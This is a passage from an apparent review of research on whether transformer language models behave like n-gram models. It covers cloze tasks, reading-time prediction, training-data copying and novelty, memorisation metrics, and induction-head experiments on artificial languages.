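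The study used a cloze task, in which people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. The dataset has 3,085 sentence openings, most of them seven to ten words long, with at least 100 answers each. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers included "hive", "swarm" and "wasp". Pythia with 160 million parameters ranked "new" third, a word that is common after "a" but has little to do with bees. The top five for the version with 2.8 billion parameters did not include "new", but did include "colony" and what look like the first parts of "hive" and "wasp".

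The rank correlation between Pythia's probabilities and 5-gram scores was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Over the same range, larger models' probabilities were generally more similar to people's answers, which correlated only weakly (0.18) with the 5-gram scores. Jacobs and Grobol took their counts from Wikipedia rather than the Pile, Pythia's training data, so counts from the Pile would probably give somewhat different figures. Removing duplicate documents from the training data also lowered the correlation, mainly in small models, which suggests that repeated phrases account for some of the correlation.

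Nguyen's results look quite different. For this comparison, Nguyen trained three sizes of transformer on one pass through each corpus and searched the full set of rules:

| Measure | 160M parameters | 420M parameters | 1.4B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories: transformer's accuracy | 63.2% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| TinyStories: agreement, one token of context | 31.4% | 30.7% | 30.5% |
| TinyStories: agreement, up to seven tokens | 77.9% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
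| Wikipedia: transformer's accuracy | 50.0% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia: agreement, one token of context | 25.9% | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Wikipedia: agreement, up to seven tokens | 63.8% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

The larger transformers predicted the text clearly better, yet top-1 agreement with the seven-token rules barely changed.

Both findings can be true, because a 5-gram score applies one fixed rule to every prediction, while Nguyen picks the best-fitting rule for each one. For example, a small model might always predict from the last two words, while a larger one does so in half of all contexts and otherwise predicts from a word five places back. Every prediction by either model matches one of these two rules, so picking the best rule each time gives 100% agreement for both. A fixed rule based on the last two words would match the small model every time and the larger one perhaps half the time.

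Agreement also depends on phrase length. In Nguyen's figures, agreement with one-token rules falls slightly as models grow, while agreement with seven-token rules holds steady or rises. Because of backoff, a 5-gram score often uses fewer than four words of context, so it may give most weight to the short patterns that larger models follow less closely. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement with rules of up to four tokens hardly changed either. On Wikipedia, it was 54.2% for the smallest model and 54.4% for the largest. Being able to choose a rule therefore probably hides some of the change. Nguyen's largest model was also only about nine times the size of the smallest, while the larger Pythia model was 40 times the size of the smaller one.

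### Reading times

Psychologists have known for about two decades that people read a word faster when it is likely to follow the previous one. At first, better language models also predicted reading times better. But in 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that surprisal from Pythia predicted reading times best after about 2 billion training tokens and less well after that. Larger models also predicted reading times less well than smaller ones.

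Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times depend mostly on short n-grams, which language models match less and less as they improve. Pythia's correlations with bigrams and trigrams peak around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens.

The eye-tracking data came from 470 people who read short passages and 14 who read a novel. In the passages, surprisal from single words or bigrams predicted reading times best, and longer n-grams did progressively worse. In three families of transformer, each checkpoint's correlation with n-gram surprisal rose and fell with its correlation with reading times. When the n-gram model used bigrams, the correlation between these two correlations across checkpoints was between 0.88 and 0.99 for every family and every measure of reading time.

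These very high figures should be interpreted with caution because they compare checkpoints from the same training runs, and anything else that peaks at the same point in training would produce a similar result. The best transformer checkpoints also predicted reading times slightly better than the n-gram models did. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the transformers may have learned a better way to smooth the counts, or that readers also respond to links in meaning between words. They do not claim that people read using phrase statistics alone.

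They attribute this to how quickly the eyes move on, which leaves time for only a shallow prediction. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to prepare the next eye movement before it has fully worked out how the word fits the sentence. People in a cloze task have time to think about the meaning, which would explain why larger models match their answers better but match reading times worse.

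Together, the two results suggest that stronger models make more use of the rest of the sentence to predict rare words than weaker models do. Oh and Schuler found that more powerful models gave higher probabilities to rare words, especially nouns and adjectives, so the reading times predicted from those probabilities were too short. A rare noun such as "hive" has low counts in any n-gram table, but it may be quite likely if "bees" appears earlier in the sentence.

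## Agreement by task and copying in generated text

The comparisons so far mostly used running text such as stories and web pages. In question answering, the words that determine the answer may be far from it, so a single n-gram rarely covers both. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) therefore counted pairs of related phrases. The counts matched a model's predictions best on trivia questions, with no significant match on translation or school mathematics.

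### Counting pairs of related phrases

One of the trivia questions asks which female artist had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". The method pairs each three-word phrase in the question with the answer, ignoring some small words. A separate neural network scores how close the two phrases are in meaning, and only the closest pairs stay in. For this question, they include "time ever saw" with "roberta flack". The last step is to search the Pile for documents that contain both phrases, however far apart:

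pair score = times both phrases occur in the same document ÷ times the question phrase occurs

If "time ever saw" occurred 1,000 times and shared a document with "roberta flack" 300 times, the score would be 0.3.

Wang and colleagues compare these scores with the probability that Pythia gives the answer phrase after the question, which is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens. They measure distributional memorization as the rank correlation between the scores and the probabilities over all the pairs in a test. The correlation is 1 if sorting the pairs by score and by probability gives the same order.

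Dividing by the count of the question phrase keeps common question phrases from scoring high just because they are common, but the formula doesn't correct for how common the answer is. "United States" occurs in so many documents that almost any question phrase appears in at least one of them, and a language model also gives it a fairly high probability in many contexts. Answer length could have a similar effect, because longer answers are rarer in the corpus and their probabilities are products of more token probabilities. Either effect could produce a positive correlation even if the model had learned no link between the question and the answer.

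A further test partly addresses this problem. For each test example, the researchers took 50 documents from the Pile and estimated how far training on each document had reduced Pythia's loss on the answer. Documents with both phrases reduced the loss more than documents with only the answer phrase, so the link between the phrases seems to matter.

### Results by task

| Task | Rank correlation with pair scores | Trend in larger models |
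|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | above 0.35 with three-word phrases | rises |
| Exam questions that test knowledge, such as geography (MMLU) | above 0.25 with three-word phrases | falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning, such as algebra (MMLU) | strongest with five-word phrases | falls |
| Translation between European languages (WMT) | not significant | – |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | not significant | – |

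Even the highest of these rank correlations, 0.35, is modest, since it means that one ranking explains about 12% of the variance in the other.

On trivia questions, the ∞-gram model's correlation with Pythia was below 0.25. This may be partly because the calculation skips any token to which the ∞-gram model gives probability zero, which has the same effect as giving it probability 1. An answer containing a token that never followed the matched phrase can therefore outrank an answer containing one that rarely did.

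Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorization, so they read a weak correlation as evidence that a model generalises. This is hard to accept for mathematics, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and we can learn little about how a capable model does a task from one that cannot do it. For translation, the correlation may be weak because the data are sparse. The Pile is mostly English, so an English phrase and its Hungarian equivalent will rarely occur in the same document, and the scores will be noisy.

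In models with more than about 400 million parameters, translations were better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, the models' training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models transfer translation skills between languages.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for two of the tasks, using phrases that were either common or rare in the training data. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia answered 17% of trivia questions correctly with common phrases and 9% with rare ones. On mathematics, it scored 2.6% with common phrases and 2.8% with rare ones. That is a difference of two or three problems on a test of about a thousand, though they interpret it as a benefit of less familiar instructions.

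### The same measure during training

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* tracks distributional memorization through Pythia's training, using trivia questions and the ∞-gram model instead of pair scores. It also measures how many independent directions the model's internal representations spread over. The representations collapsed briefly at the start, then expanded into two to three times as many directions, and later contracted again.

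The correlation with the ∞-gram model rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Trivia accuracy improved mostly after the peak. The researchers conclude that the models learned short-phrase statistics during the expansion and learned to use longer contexts during the contraction.

In 72% of cases, the phrase that the ∞-gram model matched was at most four tokens long, so this correlation mainly measures agreement with very short phrases. The later gains in accuracy probably come from something else, but that could still be a statistic of the training data. The model learns the answers to trivia questions from its corpus. Wang's pair scores, which link the answer to distant words in the question, correlate more strongly with larger models, which also answer more questions correctly. The researchers describe their findings as primarily correlational.

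### Measuring how much generated text is new

Another way to look for n-gram statistics in a model is to generate text with it and check which phrases occur in the training data. N-gram novelty is the share of generated n-grams that do not occur there. Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus of four sentences generates "the cat sat on the rug". Every phrase of up to four words is in the corpus, so novelty is 0% up to n = 4. Of the two five-word phrases, only "the cat sat on the" is in the corpus, so novelty is 50% at n = 5. The full six-word sentence is not in the corpus, so novelty is 100% at n = 6.

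Human writers also repeat common phrases, so these percentages mean little without a human baseline. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built an index of the Pile that can find matches of any length. They first used the Pile's own validation text as the baseline, but 2.4% of its 1,000-token passages occurred in full in the training data, and a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date.

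The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, wrote 500 texts of 1,000 tokens without a prompt:

| Length of sequence | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia's text was slightly more novel than human text for sequences of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. Many of the long copies were software licences and standard lines of code. One 64-token run from the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

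Merrill and colleagues also tested Pythia's predictions on human text. They compared phrases that occurred in full in the training data with phrases of the same length that occurred there only without their last token. For phrases of more than ten tokens, the loss on the last token was about half as large when the training data contained the full phrase. Pythia therefore favours continuations from its corpus, although these may also be the more natural ones, which any good model would favour.

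### Model size and decoding

The first large study of this kind, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, found the opposite pattern. In text from small models trained on at most 40 gigabytes, 2–3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in human text, but long sequences were new more often than in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain the difference.

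For long sequences, their figures support this. At each token of a text, they measured the length of the longest sequence ending there that also appears in the Pile. The average was 4.7 tokens for human text, 4.1 to 4.6 for text from Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, and 5.1 to 6.2 for text from those with a billion or more. Small models therefore copied slightly less than people did, as in the earlier study, and large ones copied more.

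Model size cannot explain the result for short sequences. Smaller Pythia models produced more new short sequences than larger ones, which widens the gap with the earlier study. Differences in decoding could explain the result. A model that samples from its full distribution occasionally draws a very unlikely token, which usually forms new two-token sequences with the tokens before and after it. Decoding methods that exclude unlikely tokens prevent this, and in the Pythia experiments they made short sequences less novel than those in human text.

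Decoding also had a large effect on longer sequences. At a temperature of 0.5, which strongly favours likely tokens, only 71% of Pythia's ten-token sequences were new, compared with 93% under ordinary sampling. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall, produced a 408-token passage from the training data, though only one document was tested because beam search without a prompt gives the same output every time. Novelty figures therefore depend on the decoding method as well as the model.

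Wang and colleagues thought their translation results contradicted the finding that larger models are less novel, because larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur in the same document in the Pile. They suggested that Merrill and colleagues had encouraged copying by prompting with text similar to the training data, but the main comparison of model sizes used no prompts. A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. An English phrase and its Spanish translation can each be common in the Pile without occurring in the same document. Wang and colleagues also counted new pairs instead of calculating their share of all pairs, and a better translator might produce more pairs of every kind.

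### Newer models and new ideas

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make text more novel. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo models. When they asked for a line of poetry, 41% of the five-token sequences from the 7-billion-parameter base model were new, compared with 71% from its instruction-tuned version and 36% in the reference poems. On problems that required using household objects in unusual ways, the figures were 52% for the base model, 56% for the tuned version and 60% for the reference solutions. The figure for the reference poems may be low because some of them were already in the training data.

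Exact matching treats a paraphrase as new. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead searched the full training data of two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, for passages with a similar meaning. They divided each similarity score by the typical score for new human text, so a score above 1 means the text is closer to the training data than new human text usually is. When continuing a document, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Both scored higher without a prompt. On question-answering and rewriting tasks, the larger SmolLM2 models produced less novel text than the smaller ones, and instruction tuning again increased novelty.

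An example from Davydov and colleagues shows that novelty is hard to interpret. The question was what happens if you swallow gum. The base model's answer, that it is not harmful, scored 4.88, while the instruction-tuned model's answer, that gum can block the digestive system, scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the second answer may be more novel partly because it is less accurate.

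Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction by people and by two OLMo models. The researchers measured an expression's n-gram novelty by how low a probability the ∞-gram model gave it. In about 91% of ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions, the writers did not find the expression creative. But creative expressions were rare throughout, and higher novelty did raise the odds of a creative rating.

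However, about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which consists of ordinary phrases. In the OLMo models' text, but not in human text, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context. A new sequence of words can express a new idea, paraphrase an old one or be a mistake.

### Tracing a response to the training data

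The matching tool OLMoTrace searches all of an OLMo model's training data, including the examples used for instruction tuning. For each position in the response, one search of a suffix array finds the longest match starting there (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). The search finds where the text would fall in the array's alphabetical order, and the longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. In the twelve-word example used earlier to explain suffix arrays, "sat on the dog" does not occur but would fall just before "sat on the mat", and the longest match is "sat on the".

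The system discards matches that lie inside longer ones, cross a sentence boundary or cut a word in half. Of the rest, it keeps those made up of the least common tokens, one match for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 458 tokens. The matches shown average 10.4 tokens, according to Liu's dissertation.

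The number of matches kept depends on the length of the response, so the amount of highlighted text does not measure how much a model has copied. New human writing would also produce matches. In the Pythia study, about 2% of ten-token sequences in new human text occurred in the Pile, which would be about nine in a response of this length. OLMo's training data is more than ten times larger, so it would probably contain more of these sequences.

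The developers warn users not to assume that a retrieved document caused the response. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem and writes a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line occurs in the training data, but anyone who did the calculation in standard notation would write it too.

In a test of moral reasoning, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports little verbatim overlap between OLMo's responses and its training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. But decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so these shares do not show that decisions are less likely to be copied.

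OLMoTrace can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes tests on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, so the true source often did not rank first for passages longer than about 15 tokens. An n-gram novelty score would count much of the same code as new.

### Memorised or merely likely

Researchers often call a passage memorised if the model, given the beginning, is likely to produce the rest word for word. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, object that the ending may simply be common. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it is a standard placeholder name, even if that exact sentence is in the training data. They therefore add a second condition:

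P(ending | its own beginning) ÷ P(ending | beginnings in general) > threshold

To estimate the denominator, they average the probability that the model gives the ending after each of 5,000 random passages from the training data. If an ending has a probability of 0.2 after its own beginning and the average is 0.1, the ratio is only 2, and the ending is just likely in general. If the average is 0.00001, the ratio is 20,000, and the ending depends heavily on that beginning. Wang's pair scores don't correct for common answers in this way.

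The metric needs no retraining, unlike the more rigorous method of training a second model without the passage and comparing the two models. Tiwari and colleagues used both methods on a small GPT-2 model for 50 Wikipedia passages, and the results had a correlation of 0.71.

They then tested the largest models in Meta's OPT and Llama families. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that counted as memorised under the usual definition failed the new condition. The share was highest for short endings such as the names of well-known people and places. Even among passages that occurred only once in the Pile, about 40% failed. An n-gram table would record a single example of such a passage, but the model's prediction apparently draws on many similar texts.

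A model may still have drawn on its training data to produce an ending that fails the condition. One low-scoring example is the name of Leon Jaworski, a special prosecutor in the Watergate affair, which the model could only have learned from text. The low score suggests the name does not depend on one particular passage. The percentages depend on the threshold, which Tiwari and colleagues set for each model using the average ratio for a set of easily predicted endings.

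As the models grew, more passages met both conditions, but their share of all passages counted as memorised under the usual definition generally fell. Larger models therefore reproduce more training text, and a growing part of it seems to be text that is likely in many contexts. This is some evidence that the longer matches in larger models' text partly reflect better prediction of common phrasing, and not only memorisation. However, the threshold changes from model to model, which could account for some of the trend.

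## Experiments with artificial languages

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in a natural text, so when a transformer's prediction differs from one based on n-gram counts, it is hard to tell which is more accurate. Researchers can avoid this problem by training transformers on an artificial language they design. They then know the true probability of every next symbol and can calculate exactly what any n-gram model would predict. They can also choose whether n-gram statistics are enough to predict the language, and whether those statistics stay the same from one text to the next.

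### Storing an n-gram model in a transformer

Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that for any n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every string exactly the same probability. Their simplest construction uses one attention head for each token of context. (An attention head is one copy of the attention operation, with its own weights, and a layer usually has several.)

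A single layer needs three attention heads to copy a 4-gram model. Each head attends only to a single token, and together they cover the latest three, so their combined outputs identify the context. The network converts these outputs into a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position stands for that context. Multiplying the list by the output weights gives the row of next-token probabilities for that context.

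This transformer therefore contains the whole n-gram table, with a row for every possible context. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 4-gram table would need about 10¹⁴ rows. The proof also requires heads that can ignore a token completely, whereas standard attention gives every token some weight. Svete and Cotterell expect standard attention to approximate the same models but do not prove it.

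They also construct a transformer with one head in each of n−1 layers, where each layer passes tokens along by one place, and another with a single head in a single layer and some less standard components. Because these different networks can make identical predictions, they conclude that where individual heads attend does not reliably show whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model.

### Learning random n-gram models

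A transformer that can represent an n-gram model may still fail to learn it from examples. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) generated random n-gram models, trained transformers on 50,000 strings from each, and compared the transformers with classical counting methods. They also tested a simple neural network that takes only the last n−1 symbols as input.

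In some of the random models, every context had its own arbitrary probabilities, so the continuations of one context were no clue to those of another. In others, the contexts shared parameters, so similar contexts had similar continuations. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average extra loss per string from using the learned probabilities instead of the true ones:

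| Source | Classical counting | Neural n-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, n = 6, 8 symbols | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary, n = 6, 16 symbols | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared, n = 6, 16 symbols | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared, n = 8, 64 symbols | 25.7 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Shared, n = 12, 256 symbols | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

With arbitrary probabilities, counting did much better than the transformer. For n = 6 and 8 symbols there are only 32,768 full-length contexts, so the training strings contain enough examples of most of them. The transformer was trained on the same strings, but its estimates were still far from the true probabilities. It can apply what it learns about one context to another, but this doesn't help when the contexts have nothing in common.

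With shared parameters, counting was still slightly ahead for short contexts but fell far behind for long ones, where most contexts are too rare for counting to work well. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the results when it says that transformers outperformed methods designed for learning n-gram models, since the neural n-gram model is such a method and did better than the transformer on every shared source in the table. The neural n-gram model probably benefits from a window of exactly the right length, which the transformer has to learn.

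Natural language is probably more like the shared sources, since phrases like "behind the" and "on the" share many continuations. If so, the predictions of a transformer trained on natural language should match the counts for frequent short phrases but not for longer ones, as the tree-gram experiments also suggest.

### Induction heads

In those experiments, each transformer learned a single source, so it could store the source's statistics in its weights. Prompt n-grams need a different mechanism, because a model's weights no longer change when it reads a prompt. The best-known candidate is the induction head, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. It usually works with a head in an earlier layer. For the string "a b c a", the steps are:

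1. In the earlier layer, each token attends to the token before it and stores a copy. The "b" is now labelled "preceded by a", the "c" is labelled "preceded by b", and the final "a" is labelled "preceded by c".
2. In the later layer, the final "a" attends to tokens labelled "preceded by a". The only one is the "b".
3. The head copies this "b" to the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

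These steps work the same way for any tokens, so an induction head can complete a pair of tokens that never occurred together in the training data.

If the current token has appeared several times, the head can attend to each token that came right after it. In "a b a c a b a", the tokens that follow "a" are "b", "c" and "b". If each gets a third of the attention, the output is 2/3 for "b" and 1/3 for "c", which are the bigram probabilities in the prompt. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues call a head that does this a statistical induction head in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024).

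They trained small transformers on sequences of two or three different symbols. A Markov chain generated each sequence, with the next symbol depending only on the current one, and the researchers drew a new chain at random for every sequence. Bigram counts from the training data as a whole are therefore of little use, since "b" may usually follow "a" in one sequence and hardly ever in the next. The best predictor uses the prompt's bigram counts with add-one smoothing:

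P(next | current) = (count(current, then next) + 1) ÷ (count(current, then anything) + number of symbols)

For "a b a c a b a" and an alphabet of three symbols, add-one smoothing gives "b" a probability of 3/6, "c" 2/6 and "a" 1/6. This method is crude for ordinary text but optimal here, because the researchers made all possible sets of probabilities equally likely. The trained transformers came close to the optimum, and their attention heads attended to the tokens that the construction predicts.

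*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* explains how attention could add the extra counts. Many models place a marker at the start of every sequence. If a head always gives this marker some attention, and the marker contributes equally to all symbols, this works like adding a fixed count to each symbol. In the example, giving the marker as much weight as three matches adds one count per symbol. Trained transformers used the marker this way when they had one, and otherwise smoothed their predictions by including partial matches.

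### Stages of learning and number of layers

Edelman and colleagues' transformers at first gave all symbols the same probability. They soon learned to predict from single-symbol frequencies in the prompt, which lowered the loss, and then improved very little for a long time. The loss dropped again as they switched to predicting from bigrams in the prompt. On sequences from random trigram models, a transformer also started with equal probabilities, then learned to use single symbols, bigrams and trigrams in turn. Networks trained on natural text learn the n-grams of their corpus in the same order.

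The single-symbol stage seems to delay the next one. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains where single-symbol frequencies were uninformative, the models learned to use bigrams sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests that the final drop comes so late because the earlier layer gets no useful signal to attend to the previous token until the later layer has begun to match identical symbols. Until then, the training favours single-symbol frequencies.

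An obvious design for longer contexts gives the earlier layer one head per token of context, as in Svete and Cotterell's construction. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers with a single head per layer could not do better than bigrams on the trigram task. But Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, trained such models for longer and found that two-layer models learned sources in which the next symbol depends on the last four. Three-layer models learned sources that depend on the last eight, the longest dependence tested.

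They also proved that three layers with one head each can reproduce prompt n-gram counts for any n. The idea is to pack the whole context into one list of numbers:

- The first layer computes a weighted average of the most recent tokens, in which each token weighs three times as much as the one after it. "A b" becomes 3/4 "a" and 1/4 "b", while "b a" becomes 3/4 "b" and 1/4 "a", so each context has its own average.
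- The second layer does the same for the tokens before each position, which records the context in which each token appeared.
- The third layer compares the current context with all the recorded ones. The match is best where every token agrees, and the head copies what came next.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced the requirement to two layers with one head each. This is probably the minimum, because an earlier result shows that a single layer would have to be exponentially wider even for bigrams. These proofs are about what a transformer can represent. The 2025 paper's proof that training finds the solution covers only a simplified model and bigrams.

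Current large models have dozens of layers, which is enough depth to use prompt n-grams of any practical length. Whether a model develops induction heads seems to depend on its training data. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026), transformers trained on text from an ordinary n-gram model developed none, while one trained on text from a hierarchical grammar developed them after about 6,000 steps. The n-gram result makes sense if the n-gram model stayed the same throughout, because only the last n−1 tokens of a prompt would then help predict the next one. In Edelman and colleagues' task, by contrast, each sequence has its own statistics, which a model can infer only from the prompt.

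### Strings from an unseen language

N-gram statistics from the prompt are ideal for predicting Markov chains, so experiments with Markov chains cannot show whether transformers use these statistics when another method would work better. *In-Context Language Learning* tested this with languages that n-grams can only approximate.

A random automaton with up to 12 states defines each language. Every state allows between one and four symbols, all equally likely, and the chosen symbol determines the next state. The same symbol can lead to different states depending on the current state, so the last two symbols do not always determine which symbols can come next. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and none of the test automata appeared in training.

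The large transformer's predictions were closer in total variation distance to those of a smoothed 3-gram model of the prompt (0.21) than to the true probabilities (0.36). Their distance from those of a standard algorithm that tries to reconstruct the automaton was 0.31. They were closest (0.16) to the predictions of a small neural network whose only input was the prompt's single-symbol, bigram and trigram statistics. A two-layer transformer was closer to the 2-gram model (0.20) than to the 3-gram model (0.25). In an eight-layer model, one head attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, whether or not the automaton had been in the same state.

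With enough training data, transformers also predicted the true probabilities more accurately than n-gram models did. But the reported distances come from models trained on 2,500 examples, while the largest training sets had 40,000, so the distances may be different for the most accurate transformers.

The distances also cover only the first 100 symbols of each prompt. That may not be enough to identify the language, and even the best possible predictor would differ noticeably from the true probabilities. A transformer and a 3-gram model given the same limited evidence could easily be closer to each other than either is to the true probabilities. Comparing the transformer with the best possible predictor would be more informative, but nobody knows an efficient way to calculate that predictor's probabilities for these languages.

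### Comparison with exact Bayesian prediction

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) chose languages for which they could calculate the best predictor. This Bayesian predictor is given the method used to generate the sources, but not which source produced the current sequence. After each symbol, it updates the probability of every possible source and averages the sources' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on sequences generated in the same way.

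In one language, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden components, which change independently of each other. The code that links symbols to pairs is different in every sequence. A predictor can ignore this structure and use smoothed bigram counts, or it can work out the code and learn the much simpler rules for each component. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the source was:

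| Predictor | Extra loss in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Smoothed bigram counts | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134 and 0.143 |
| Eight-layer transformers, trained for longer | about 0.040 |
| Best possible predictor | 0.038 |

The small transformers did slightly worse than the bigram counts, and the large ones came close to the best possible predictor. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much large models depend on n-gram counts.

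Feder and Urbanke also looked at predictions made when the current symbol appears for the first time, so the prompt has no bigram counts for it. A backoff model would use single-symbol frequencies instead. This is reasonable in one of their languages, where the distribution of what follows each symbol is a variation on a common distribution. When the variations were large, predicting from symbol frequencies after 64 symbols had a loss 0.211 bits higher than the best possible prediction, while the transformer's loss was only 0.012 bits higher. In another language, the symbols had no common distribution, and using symbol frequencies was worse than giving every symbol the same probability. The transformer trained on that language gave all symbols almost equal probabilities. Whether the transformers backed off thus depended on whether backing off had been useful in training.

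A transformer can also rely too heavily on what it learned in training. Feder and Urbanke trained one on a language in which each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of independent components, this time with a fixed code, and then shuffled the symbols. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true source, nearly the same as the Bayesian predictor's gap (2.30). Bigram counts don't depend on how symbols split into components and would eventually give the right probabilities, but 1,024 symbols are far too few to fill a table of 4,096 bigrams.

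These results suggest that transformers resemble n-gram models when n-grams predict the training data well, and otherwise learn something else if they are large enough and train for long enough. But the largest model had 26 million parameters, and none of the languages had more than 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke also point out that similar losses don't prove that the transformers perform Bayesian calculations internally.

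### Languages with a tree structure

In natural sentences, words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. Artificial grammars can imitate this nesting by starting with one hidden symbol and replacing each hidden symbol with two or three others until only visible symbols remain.

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last symbol of sentences generated by a grammar with three rounds of replacement. Every replacement in the test sentences produced three symbols, so each sentence had 27. There are more than 10¹⁶ such sentences, and only about one training sentence in 8,000 had this structure, so the models could not have solved the task by memorisation.

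The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate each level from the grammar:

1. The transformer first uses the last few symbols, as a trigram model would. This leaves it unable to tell whether the last symbol belongs to a group of three or a group of two, which puts the loss at about 1.21.
2. It then learns to recognise the previous group. This shows where the last group begins, and the loss falls to about 0.69, the level for a choice between two equally likely symbols.
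3. It learns how neighbouring groups combine into a larger one, and predicts the last symbol from that.
4. Finally, it uses the structure of the whole sentence.

For the first stage, Parley analysed a model trained for about 1,000 steps, and for the last stage, one trained for about 2 million steps. A study that stopped training early would have found a trigram model.

The best method for such grammars is the inside–outside algorithm. It works up from the visible symbols to find which hidden symbols could have produced each part of the sentence, then back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out wrong groupings. Parley trained simple classifiers to read the hidden symbols from the transformer's internal activations. Each hidden symbol became readable at the stage that required it. In the finished models, the most abstract one had become readable by the middle layer, and the prediction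 improved over the remaining layers. One would expect this order from the algorithm, although a classifier can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Transformers go through an n-gram stage on some grammars but not others. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, used sentences of four symbols, in which the last two come from the same hidden symbol. In a dense grammar, where each hidden symbol has many possible replacements, the transformer first predicted the last symbol from the one before it, as a bigram model does. It started using the first two symbols only after about a thousand times as many training steps. In a sparse grammar, where each hidden symbol has only a few common replacements, it learned to use all three earlier symbols at about the same time.

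The difference grows with the vocabulary. Doubling the number of symbols in a dense grammar doubles the time for the bigram stage and makes the full solution take about eight times as long. In a sparse grammar, the same doubling increases the total time by only about 40%. A bigram stage in natural text is therefore evidence about the statistics of language as well as about transformers.

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) looks at broad and narrow word classes instead of short and long contexts. It uses a grammar in which large classes of symbols divide into smaller ones, and reports that transformers generalise from the most abstract patterns. A model that learns this way could predict the right class of word after a phrase before it learns the counts for individual words. Its predictions would then follow n-gram statistics for word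 classes, which a table of exact phrases does not contain.

### From artificial languages to natural text

Suppose a new story mentions a "Captain Oake". After "Captain", a table of corpus bigrams would probably favour names such as "Cook" or "America", and it might give "Oake" a probability of zero. But "Oake" follows "Captain" every time in the story, so a transformer with an induction head can predict it from the prompt. Measured against corpus counts, this prediction would be classed as a departure from n-gram statistics, even though bigram counts from the prompt explain it perfectly. Corpus counts cannot capture such predictions, however large the corpus, because the phrase may occur only in the prompt.

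Repetition of this kind must cause some of the disagreement between transformers and corpus n-grams in the earlier experiments, but those experiments do not show how much. A comparison would have to combine both sets of counts, as Kim and colleagues' interpretable predictor did, and measure how closely the result matches a transformer's predictions.

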